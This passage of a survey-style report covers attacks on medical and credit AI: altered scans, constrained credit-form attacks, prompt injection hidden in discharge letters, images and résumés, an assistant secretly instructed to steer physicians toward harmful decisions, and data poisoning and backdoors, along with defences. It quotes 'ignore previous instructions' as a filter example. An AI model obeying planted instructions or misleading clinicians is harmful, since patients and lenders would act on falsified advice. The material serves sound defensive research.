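Cardiologists may be harder to fool than models because they look at coarser features. In *ECGadv* (2019), three cardiologists gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. They judged the rhythm mainly by the distance between peaks, while most of the changes were in the valleys and looked like instrument noise. A designer could copy this approach by giving the model the measured intervals between beats. A heart-attack score based on age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking has too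 few inputs for invisible changes to add up, but including a raw heart trace would add thousands of inputs.

### Tumours added to CT scans

All of these attacks try to change the model's answer without changing what a doctor sees. *CT-GAN* (2019) describes an attack that does change what the doctor sees, using a neural network to add lung tumours to a CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray) or remove them. The network learned to fill in a blanked-out cube of the scan to match the surrounding anatomy.

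Three radiologists read 80 complete scans without knowing that researchers had altered 60 of them, adding tumours to 30 and removing tumours from the other 30. The researchers put the attack's average success rate at 99.2% for adding cancer and 95.8% for removing it. Their patient-by-patient counts give only 90% for removal, since the radiologists still diagnosed cancer in nine of 90 readings of scans whose tumours were gone. A screening program that had won a $1 million competition did about as badly as the radiologists.

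The researchers then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for added tumours but only to 90% for removed ones. The warned radiologists also suspected some genuine scans and had little confidence in their answers. A simpler forgery, pasting in tumours cut from other scans, did not work. One radiologist identified all ten pasted tumours, though he also called three of ten real ones fake.

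Making a classifier resistant to small pixel changes would not help here, because the altered scan actually shows a tumour. A second reader would not reliably catch the alteration either. The researchers favour having the scanner digitally sign each file, so that any later change can be detected.

### Submitting another patient's scan

Sending in a sicker patient's image is easier than altering one, but Finlayson and colleagues expect insurers to respond to this with identity checks. An insurer could also search its records for earlier copies of an image. An invisibly altered image passes both checks because it still shows the right patient and is not a copy of an earlier one.

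This is true, but the checks would also miss some simple tricks. A clinic could photograph a different, uglier mole on the same patient, or take ten shots of the right mole and send the one the model rates most suspicious. A scan with an added tumour also passes an identity check and deceives the radiologist as well as the model. Invisible changes are most useful to someone who needs the model to be wrong and the image to raise no suspicion if an investigator examines it later.

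### Medical foundation models

Since 2018, many developers have started from a foundation model, a large network trained on a huge, varied dataset, instead of training a separate network for each task. This could make attacks easier to reuse, because many products may share the same underlying model.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested this on seven models for microscope images of tissue. They used one model, UNI2-h, to calculate a single faint noise pattern, then added that pattern to images they had not used in the calculation. The task was to recognise nine types of tissue, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The pattern cut UNI2-h's accuracy from 97% to 12%. It also reduced the accuracy of two models that were not used to make it, Virchow2 from 97% to 26% and Prov-GigaPath from 96% to 49%. Random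 noise limited to the same strength had almost no effect.

The pattern could change each colour value by up to 20 of the 256 levels, much more than in the worked example, but Wang and colleagues still describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals. Patterns tailored to particular images cut accuracy on those images to zero but left it at 95% on others, so an attack that works on all images is weaker than a tailored one. The tests covered small squares of tissue, whereas a diagnosis depends on the whole slide. The researchers expect whole-slide systems to be affected too, because these combine results from many squares, but they did not test any.

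Other foundation models take an image and a question and reply in words. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, attacked six of them using 1,000 scans and photographs. They changed only the background, not the organ or lesion, and used four freely available image models to calculate the changes. In one case, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour described the altered scan as normal.

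Each attack's score, from 0 to 1, combines a language model's judgement of how badly the diagnosis had changed with a measure of how little the image had changed. It is not the share of patients who would get a wrong diagnosis. The attack scored 0.67 and 0.63 on two open general-purpose models, InternVL and Qwen, and 0.57 on a medical model. It scored about 0.40 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.33 on MedVLM-R1, both of which write out their reasoning before they answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the paper's text gives a score of 0.41, described as nearly double that of the best earlier attack, but the table lists an earlier attack at 0.33.

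Ghosh and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more resistant to attacks, but the models they compared also differed in size and training. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) provides cleaner evidence because it compares versions of the same small model trained with and without written reasoning. After ordinary training, both versions got about 25% of attacked images right. Reasoning helped only when the researchers had also trained the model to resist attacks, and then by two percentage points.

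Some medical systems look up similar past cases before they answer. An adversary can alter an image so that the system retrieves the wrong ones. *Medusa* (Shang and Liu, 2025) reports an average attack success rate above 90% against such systems under suitable settings, even with four common defences in place.

An attacker no longer needs the hospital's own model, or even one of the same design. This makes a mole classifier easier to attack but doesn't change who would gain from an attack.

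### Why application forms are harder to alter

A mortgage application might have 30 features instead of 150,000, so tiny changes can't add up in the same way. In a weighted sum of 28 features, changing each by 0.01 would raise the score by 1.5 only if the average weight were about 5.4. Moving a feature with that weight from its lowest value to its highest would then change the score by 5.4, and even small honest differences between applicants would greatly affect their scores. An adversary therefore has to make larger changes to some fields, but doesn't need to make them invisible, since nobody knows what an applicant's income should be.

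The altered form still has to be possible, though. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy's *Constrained Adaptive Attack* lists the main obstacles. Some features, such as type of employment, are categories and can't be changed by a small amount. Others, such as the applicant's age, are fixed. Many also have to be consistent with each other. In a credit file, for example, the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts (*Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, 2023). Changing a loan's term also changes the monthly payment, so a form that altered only one of them would fail a simple arithmetic check.

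Changing one feature can also change others. Card companies, for instance, often feed their fraud models averages and totals calculated from individual payments. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation*, Melo (2023) changes a payment and then recalculates the totals that depend on it. Altering the totals directly could produce combinations that no series of payments would give.

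Each change to an application also takes effort or money, as in strategic classification. Most of this research instead limits the total change to the application, which treats a faked salary and a rounded-up savings balance as equally easy if they are the same distance from the truth. *CaFA* (2025) accounts for how hard each change is to make and learns from the data which combinations of values can occur. On three datasets, it found valid attacks more often than earlier methods did, and the changes were easier to make.

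### Attacks on credit models

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-based adversarial testing and improvement of constrained credit scoring systems*, were among the first to test a credit scoring system in real use. Working with BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, they searched for altered applications that obeyed the rules linking the fields. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) concludes from that work that an attack also has to look ordinary to bank staff where they review applications by hand. It adds that no researchers had yet checked their measures of "ordinary" against human judgement.

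Public tests now cover many more models. Thibault Simonetto, a member of the same group, describes a benchmark called TabularBench in his doctoral thesis. It includes more than 200 models, which use 14 training methods on five datasets. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) uses part of it to compare nine kinds of model. The credit data had 28 features and nine rules linking them. The researchers attacked only cases from one of the two classes, and the table gives the percentage of these that each model still classified correctly. For the last column, they calculated the changes on a neural network called VIME and then submitted the altered cases to the model named in the row.

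| Model | Unaltered | Attacked directly | Attack transferred from VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 6.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| TabPFN v2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 |

Random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees, and TabPFN is a foundation model for tables. STG is a neural network that learns to ignore features it doesn't need, which may help explain why it was the most robust. It was also the most robust on data from intensive care patients, where its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 63.6% while XGBoost's fell from 80.4% to 35.7%. On unaltered credit data, STG's and XGBoost's accuracy differed by less than two points, so a lender that compared them only on past cases would have had no reason to prefer STG.

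The last column shows that the random forest is less robust than the other columns suggest. A direct attack on a forest has to search by trial and error, because decision trees have no useful gradient. The changes that worked on VIME were much more effective against the forest, so the direct attack had failed to find the forest's weak points. Reviewers should ask for results from several attacks, including transferred ones, before they believe a robustness figure.

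These results exaggerate the danger in one respect, because the adversary in the direct attacks knew everything about the model and could alter any field the rules allowed. A real applicant's entries would have to match his payslips and tax records. The percentages measure how fragile a model is, but they don't show how many applicants could exploit it.

### Training on altered inputs

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered inputs. In mathematical terms, the developer looks for the internal numbers θ that solve

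min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label and δ a change within the allowed limit. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner step finds the change that raises the loss most for each input, usually by PGD, and the outer step adjusts the model to lower the loss on the changed inputs. The two steps alternate throughout training.

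For a weighted sum, the developer can solve the inner step exactly. The worst change moves the score by e times the sum of the absolute weights, so a case is safe only if its score is on the right side of the threshold by more than that. Training therefore tends to produce small weights and leave out features that help only a little. LASSO, which the researchers in Kenya used for their standard rules, also penalises the sum of the absolute weights, but to keep a model simple.

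Pramana and colleagues applied the defence to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that answers questions about images. Their test data covered eight kinds of medical image, including skin photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent for the versions without written reasoning.

| Training | Unaltered images | Images altered by PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary medical training | 95.4 | 26.1 |
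| Adversarial medical training | 92.8 | 82.3 |

Ordinary medical training made the model much more accurate but also much easier to fool. Adversarial training removed most of this weakness, though it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.7 points. The researchers tested the defence only against the type of attack they had used in training. They did not try other types or attacks designed to get around the defence, so 82% is probably too optimistic.

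The loss of accuracy can be much larger. In *Adversaries with Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) trained a network to sort the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, into ten classes. Adversarial training cut its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 93.1% to 79.8%, and its accuracy under attack was still only 45.5%. How much accuracy a hospital should give up for protection is partly an ethical question, since every extra error on an unaltered image may be a missed diagnosis.

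On credit data, the results depend on the model. Djilani and colleagues had limited success retraining a table foundation model in the usual way. They did better by leaving the model unchanged and altering the example cases it uses, which raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%. An adversarially trained STG reached 81.5% under attack, well above the 66.0% that the ordinary version scored with no attack. This is possible because the test covers only one class. A model can score higher on one class by assigning more cases to it, but it may then make more mistakes on the other, so a lender should ask for both error rates.

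*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) found that adding engineered constraints, which an altered application must also satisfy, was as effective a defence as adversarial retraining. For example, a lender could calculate a new feature from several existing ones and reject any form in which the new feature doesn't match the others. An adversary who knows the formula can still satisfy it, but has fewer combinations of values to choose from.

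Several early defences looked strong because they blocked the usual attacks. They made the gradient useless, for example by adding steps that PGD could not compute a gradient through, but the inputs that the model misclassified still existed. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2018 how to get around a series of such defences. Finlayson and colleagues noted that year that, on a large collection of everyday photographs, the model with the best defence still classified only 27.9% correctly under direct attack. The random forest's result on credit data is a milder case of the same problem.

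### Smoothing and its guarantee

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing offers proof, within limits, that a stronger attack won't succeed. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If an attacker makes a small change to the image, the noise is large enough that the copies of the altered image mostly overlap with those of the original, so the vote can't change much.

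Pramana and colleagues restate the guarantee, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019. No change smaller than R can alter the answer, where

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

In the formula, σ is the standard deviation of the noise the system adds to each pixel value. The most common answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 2.33. The formula measures the size of a change by squaring the change in every pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root.

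If σ is 0.25 and 99% of the noisy copies of a mole photograph come out as benign, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The attack in the worked example changed 150,528 values by 0.01 each, which comes to 3.9 when measured the same way as R, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A change of 0.58 spread evenly over the photograph is about 0.0015 per value, less than half of one brightness level. To cover the attack at the same 99%, σ would have to be about 1.7, which is more than the whole range from black to white, and the model could hardly recognise a mole through that much noise.

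Nobody can break the guarantee for changes within its size limit, but an adversary can make a larger change, and a visible patch or an added tumour can easily exceed the limit. The guarantee also ensures only that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. In practice, the system estimates p₁ from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance of error and requires running the model many times for every patient. Pramana and colleagues describe the amount of computation as an unsolved problem for large medical models.

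### Ensembles and filters

An ensemble combines the answers of several models, in the hope that an input that fools one will not fool the rest. Random forests and XGBoost are both ensembles, often of hundreds of trees, but on credit data an attack calculated on a single neural network reduced their accuracy to 6.5% and 10.2%.

Adversaries can also use several models to prepare an attack. Wang and colleagues found that a noise pattern calculated on several pathology models in turn did less damage to each of those models but worked more evenly on others. A hospital that combined three similar pathology models might therefore gain little protection. It would probably do better to combine sources that an adversary has to alter separately, such as the photograph of a mole and the laboratory report on the removed tissue.

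Filters are meant to remove the adversary's changes before the image reaches the model, for instance by adding a little noise or by compressing and rebuilding the picture. Ghosh and colleagues tested both kinds against their background attack. The attack's score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures only the damage to the diagnosis, fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on the medical model BioMedLlama. The filters helped considerably, but the attack still partly worked. It was not designed to defeat them, so an adversary who knew which filter a hospital used could probably do better by accounting for it when calculating the changes.

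### Preparing only for likely goals

Ordinary adversarial training assumes that the adversary gains from any wrong answer. Ehrenberg and colleagues argue that this is usually too pessimistic, and that preparing for attacks nobody wants to make needlessly lowers accuracy. In their method, the developer lists which wrong answers an adversary might want. The inner step of training then searches only for changes to the input that produce one of those answers.

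They first measured how pessimistic the usual assumption is. Their adversarially trained network classified 45.5% of photographs correctly when any of the nine wrong answers would satisfy the adversary. With the same limit on changes to the photographs, its accuracy rose to 58.5% on average when only three wrong answers would satisfy the adversary, and to 69.9% when only one would. The training had sacrificed accuracy for resistance to attacks that these adversaries would never make.

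Networks that Ehrenberg and colleagues trained against the adversary's actual goals resisted attacks much better than networks given ordinary adversarial training, and were generally more accurate on unaltered images. Guessing the goals wrong reduced the benefit, but the researchers describe this risk as often manageable. They simulated the adversaries, so the results don't show how well a hospital or lender could guess what real ones want.

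An insurer might use a mole classifier to decide whether to pay for removals. A clinic gains when a benign mole looks malignant and has no reason to want the opposite, so a developer who considered only clinics could alter only the benign images during training. That would leave the classifier open to missed cancers, the worst error for patients, because the threat model also includes an insurer that wants fewer removals and intruders who want to do harm.

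## Models that read notes, letters and documents

A single written sentence may be enough to mislead a language model, whereas fooling a mole classifier takes calculated changes to thousands of pixels. Hospitals are starting to use language models to summarise discharge letters and suggest treatments, and a lender can use one to read payslips and bank statements. In each case, someone with an interest in the decision may have written part of what the model reads.

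### Commands and evidence in the same text

Ordinary software keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes, so an applicant who types "approve this loan" into the income field of an online form gets an error message. A language model receives a hospital's request ("summarise this letter") and the letter as one sequence of text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) calls the request the trusted prompt and the letter untrusted data, but the model has no dependable way to tell them apart. If the letter contains text that looks like a command, the model may carry it out. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In the paper's example, an employer asks a model to assess a CV to which the candidate has added an instruction. The candidate could hide the instruction from human readers by using white text on a white background, and the software would still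 read it.

Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor could type a command in SQL, the language of database commands, into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately, but language models can't yet reliably keep the two apart. *SoK* (2026), a study of these attacks, cites a post called "Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)", which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025.

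A planted sentence can cause a wrong decision in three ways. The model may follow an instruction in it, treat a false claim in it as true, or give bad advice so convincingly that a doctor or loan officer follows it. These need different defences; for example, a filter that looks for commands will not flag a false statement that the patient has never smoked.

### Obeying planted instructions

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). In half of them, a program secretly added text to the patient's third message. Some additions promoted a product that could seem reasonable, such as red ginseng for diabetes. Others cited invented studies in favour of dangerous drugs. The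 models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 altered conversations (94.4%) and in four of the 108 unaltered ones. In 75 of the altered conversations, the models were still making the recommendation two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

The researchers then tried larger models on one case, a pregnant woman with nausea. The added text promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. The attack succeeded in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With so few runs, even five successes out of five are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 50%. The attacker also had the advantage of adding text to the patient's own message, which a model should normally follow. Doing that would take something like a malicious browser extension. A line in a referral letter might influence a model less.

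Attackers can also put instructions in images. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used 18 images of confirmed cancers, including melanomas, and told vision language models to describe the organ but say it looked healthy. The instruction appeared in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image before it, sometimes in tiny or very faint letters. Across 594 attacks, the share of cancers the models missed rose sharply.

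| Model | Missed without the instruction | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Newer models have replaced all four, but at least some later ones have the same weakness. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of adding false captions to 100 clips of surgical video. A caption that stayed on screen throughout cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 50% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. When the caption appeared only early in the clip, Gemini's accuracy was 71%.

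In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters and asked Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, to summarise them. One instruction was a fake style guide requiring a reassuring tone. In the paper's example, the normal summary named a kidney cancer, while the manipulated one offered only general reassurance. An automated judge that saw the summaries but not the letters flagged two of the 50. Two physicians who reviewed a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of those with missing diagnoses. A doctor who read only the summary would be just as unlikely to notice the omission.

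Hauke and colleagues also planted instructions to recommend nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, which would benefit the drug company in their threat model. A fake prescribing note succeeded in 35 of 50 cases, but the model cited the note in 30 of the answers, which exposed the attack. Another version, which imitated the technical markers that divide up a model's input, succeeded in all 50 cases, and no answer mentioned any instruction.

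### Believing planted facts

An adversary can also write a false statement and leave the model to draw the conclusion. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Doctors inserted false recommendations into real discharge letters, such as drinking a glass of cold milk every day to soothe the oesophagus. The researchers also used fictional patient cases and health myths from the discussion site Reddit. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where the study took place, gives nine models and more than a million prompts, while The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

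Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false advice 46.1% of the time when it appeared in discharge letters, but 8.9% of the time in the Reddit material. Among the usable models, GPT-4o accepted the least, at 10.6% overall, while some small models accepted more than 60%. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. Adding to the prompt that a senior clinician agreed with the advice raised acceptance, while adding that many people agreed lowered it by almost 20 percentage points.

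The models probably accept claims in clinical language too readily, but this may not explain the whole gap between letters and Reddit posts. The Reddit myths were already in circulation, so the models' training data may have included people debunking them online, whereas the doctors made up the advice in the letters.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a false statement changes a model's answer. Eleven model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 10,932 medical questions, then answered each again with one false sentence added in support of a wrong answer. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the models abandoned 51.5% of their originally correct answers. That share was 69.5% when the false sentence was attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note. In one example, a false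 rule of this kind led a model to change its correct answer about how to manage a melanoma.

Accuracy on the original questions was a poor predictor of resistance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.5% on them and GPT-5.4 scored 81.3%, but adding a sentence to the questions changed 65.0% of Gemini's correct answers and only 36.1% of GPT-5.4's. These last two figures may somewhat overstate the models' failures. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the questions judged that the original answer was still correct after the added sentence only 84% of the time, so some of the changed answers may have been defensible.

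Both studies used false medical claims, which a model can compare with what it learned in training. False facts about a particular person are harder to catch. If a letter falsely says that a patient stopped smoking in 2015, nothing in medicine contradicts it, and a heart-attack risk score based on the letter will be too low. Most of the facts a mortgage lender needs, such as an applicant's income, are of this kind, so a model with more general knowledge would help a hospital more than a lender.

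### Steering the doctor

Hospitals often answer worries about AI errors by saying that a doctor makes the final decision. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested how much protection this gives. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in intensive care for brain injury and disease, and gave them an AI assistant for diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one designed to steer the physician towards correct choices and the other towards harmful ones.

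| | Assistant told to help | Assistant told to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the misleading assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

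The 2% is the rate with a helpful assistant, so the experiment does not show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. The researchers also controlled the assistant's instructions and picked the decisions it would target, which is more control than an attacker would normally get from a line in a letter. A doctor with a real patient might also have asked a colleague. Even so, these were specialists in their own field, and a difference of 47 percentage points is too large to dismiss. A mortgage officer who relies on a model's summary of a 60-page file may be no harder to mislead, although nobody has run the equivalent experiment on lenders.

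### Hidden text in applications

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an applicant hiding instructions for a lender's or insurer's model in loan or insurance documents, and no published count of such cases.

Job applications are the closest comparison, since the applicant writes the document, wants a favourable answer and expects software to read it. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés held by the recruitment software company hireEZ. They flagged 2,030, about 1%, for text a person would not see, such as white letters or one-point type. In the data that go back furthest, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

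More than 90% of the hidden passages were lists of skills, invented experience and similar material, and contained no command. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019 to get through keyword searches, before language models commonly screened résumés.

The researchers call 1% a conservative lower bound, but their own checks make that less certain. About 14% of the flagged résumés were probably false alarms. They also found nothing hidden in 100 résumés that two detectors had passed, but a sample of 100 cannot rule out hidden content in as many as 3% of the résumés that pass.

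The 1% rate of hidden text may not hold for lenders' files, because false statements on a mortgage application can lead to prosecution and a hidden list of skills wouldn't help a loan applicant. The finding most likely to carry over is that applicants plant facts more often than commands. If it does, a filter for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would address the less common problem.

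### Removing what a person cannot see

A lender can remove most hidden text by turning each file into page images and reading only what is visible. For grant applications, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a related system that converts every submission into a standard form before the model reads it and records any attempted prompt injection as part of the evaluation.

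Looking for text that people can't see works better than looking for suspicious wording, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other part of a résumé. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built a detector that checks font size, colour and position, then uses a language model to judge whether the hidden passage looks deliberate. It costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. They also tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. PromptGuard found five of them and PromptArmor found seven. DataSentinel found 87, but more than 99% of its alarms were false.

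Removing hidden text leaves a false sentence in ordinary black type in place. Very faint letters in a scan, like those Clusmann and colleagues used, might also remain after the conversion.

### Fixed fields and no power to approve

A designer can limit the effect of an instruction planted in a document by separating the model that reads the document from the rule that makes the decision. Suppose a lender lets the model return only an employer's name, a pay period and a gross salary, each in a fixed format. An ordinary program rejects anything else and passes the three values to the mortgage rule, which never receives the payslip. The model can't carry out the command "approve this applicant" because it can't return a decision. An instruction could still make the model report a monthly salary of $9,000 when the payslip shows $4,000, but the lender can compare that number with a payroll record.

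The model that reads the documents should also have access only to what it needs. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who tells a hospital's model to ignore its instructions and list every patient with HIV. A model that can open only one patient's record could not produce that list, even if it followed the user's instruction.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues list limits on a model's actions among the recognised defences, but measurements of how well these limits work in medicine or lending are hard to find. The argument for them is mostly logical, in that nobody can trick a model into approving a loan if it has no means of approving one.

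Discharge letters are harder to reduce to fields than payslips, because they may contain important details that the designer did not expect. A hospital could list the diagnoses that matter most for a decision and require the model to answer "yes", "no" or "not stated" for each, quoting the sentence that supports the answer. A program can then confirm that the sentence appears in the letter. This would catch an invented quotation, but not a true diagnosis that the model marked "not stated" or a false one that someone had written into the letter.

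### Checking each judgment separately

*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) presents a defence for the free text that remains. The defence begins after the system has made a first decision. A small model labels every sentence in the record as either a finding, such as a test result, or a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation. A larger model then assesses whether any judgment could have influenced the decision. If so, it checks each judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge. The program deletes the judgments that fail, and the system decides again.

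The researchers tested this on 591 medical exam questions with eight kinds of planted text, two that gave instructions and six written to persuade. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed to the wrong answer the adversary had chosen. "Team" means a system in which several copies of a model act as different clinicians on harder cases.

| Defence | Single Qwen3.8-27B | Team of Llama-3.3-70B |
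|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 60.9 |
| A warning in the prompt | 20.1 | 61.1 |
| Repeating the task after the record | 23.6 | 55.5 |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspected injections | 14.3 | 23.9 |
| Checking judgments against findings | 4.1 | 7.4 |

Accuracy on unaltered questions changed by less than half a point, and the extra processing cost about $2 per 1,000 records. Training a model to ignore commands in its data was much less effective. A version of Llama trained this way still followed those commands 54.7% of the time when it ran as a team, and the team's accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 81% to 62%.

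Warnings worked better in an earlier experiment. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Omar reports that a one-line warning greatly reduced how often models elaborated on made-up diseases and tests. But that study planted a single invented term, which is easier to doubt than a note that cites the consensus of specialists. A warning is easy to add, so a designer may as well include one, but shouldn't rely on it.

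Adding more models to the discussion did not reliably help either. The Llama team followed the planted text more often than a single Llama, which followed it 52.2% of the time. Every member of the team reads the same record, so the text can lead most of them to the same wrong answer. The separate check works better because the model has a narrower question to answer. Sakib and colleagues took cases in which a model had followed the planted text and asked the same model to compare that text with the patient's findings. It then rejected the text 84% to 89% of the time.

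An adversary who could see the system's answer and rewrite the text up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. The defence also discards some good advice. On the hardest questions, a true note from a colleague raised one team's accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the defence, because the model deleted notes it lacked the information to confirm.

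A hospital that compares defences should ask how serious the remaining errors are, as well as how many remain. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) planted unsafe advice in patients' questions and in reference documents and tested 13 models. They found that a defence could reduce the number of harmful answers without a matching reduction in severely harmful ones.

Hauke and colleagues tried to detect manipulation from the model's internal activity. A second model translated that activity into words, and the automated judge read the translation. The judge flagged 49 of 50 cases with the fake style guide, compared with two when it read only the summaries. It flagged only seven of 50 with the nifedipine instruction that imitated technical markers. With Llama, it flagged letters containing that instruction no more often than clean letters. The method requires access to the model's internal activity,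 so a hospital that rents a commercial model would need the supplier to run it.

### Independent records and first opinions

Models can often resist a false claim when they are also given the truth. In another test, Zhou and colleagues gave the models a true statement supporting the right answer and a false one supporting each wrong answer. The models then changed 18.7% of their correct answers, down from 51.5%, and average accuracy was almost the same as with no added text. The researchers could supply the true statement because they knew the right answer, but a hospital would have to find it in a trusted guideline and might not find the right one. Some of the improvement may also have come from the false statements contradicting each other.

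The independent record of facts about a person has to come from a source the applicant or patient does not control, such as a payroll company or a laboratory. Sakib and colleagues' defence assumes the findings in the patient's record are true, so it would accept an altered blood result and might delete a correct diagnosis that conflicted with it.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. A clinic could require doctors to record a provisional diagnosis and treatment before the system shows its advice. It could also log every change the doctor makes afterwards, so that a colleague can review those that would be dangerous if the advice were wrong.

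This takes time, especially when the model summarizes long letters to save the doctor from reading them, because she can't form an independent view from the summary. It is also unclear how well her first opinion would withstand an assistant that could keep producing arguments, like the one in Barrit and colleagues' experiment. A clinic could reserve the full procedure for decisions where an error would do serious harm, such as stopping a drug or ruling out cancer, and let doctors rely on summaries for routine letters.

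## Tampering with the training data and the model

Tampering with the training data or the model itself can affect every later decision, whereas a false sentence in a discharge letter can cause a model to make a wrong prediction about one patient.

### Overall damage, single targets and hidden triggers

In the crudest form of data poisoning, an adversary lowers a model's overall accuracy by changing the labels on some training cases, for instance from "fraud" to "honest". *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds the model caught from 88% to 47%. A developer would probably notice a drop that large if the test data had correct labels.

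Targeted poisoning changes a model's answer for one case, or one kind of case, and leaves its other answers unchanged. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested the simplest version on 30 public datasets. He copied the target case exactly, gave the copy the wrong label, and replaced a random row among up to 2,400 past cases with it. Foundation models for tables, such as TabPFN, reread the past cases for every prediction, so the false copy takes effect immediately. The percentages below are the share of TabPFN's correct answers that became wrong.

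| False copies | Credit data | Mammography data | Average of all 30 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 29 | 65 |
| 2 | 39 | 66 | 90 |
| 3 | 73 | 84 | 97 |

Performance on other cases hardly changed, so a check of overall accuracy would have missed the attack. Alparslan also retrained older kinds of model on the altered data, and the attack's effect on them varied widely. One false copy changed 98.7% of a random forest's correct answers but only 1.8% of those from logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. A weighted sum probably has too few adjustable numbers to make an exception for one person. This is a reason to keep a heart-attack score simple, although logistic regression was also the weakest model before the attack.

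Tampering with the training data is easiest for an employee who records the outcomes of past loans and then applies for a loan himself. If the model reads a live table, he could add a false row and delete it after the decision.

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. For example, a mark in one corner of a photograph could make a mole classifier call any mole benign. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) points out that such a model can keep its accuracy on unaltered cases. An ordinary test would therefore miss the backdoor.

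### How little false data is enough

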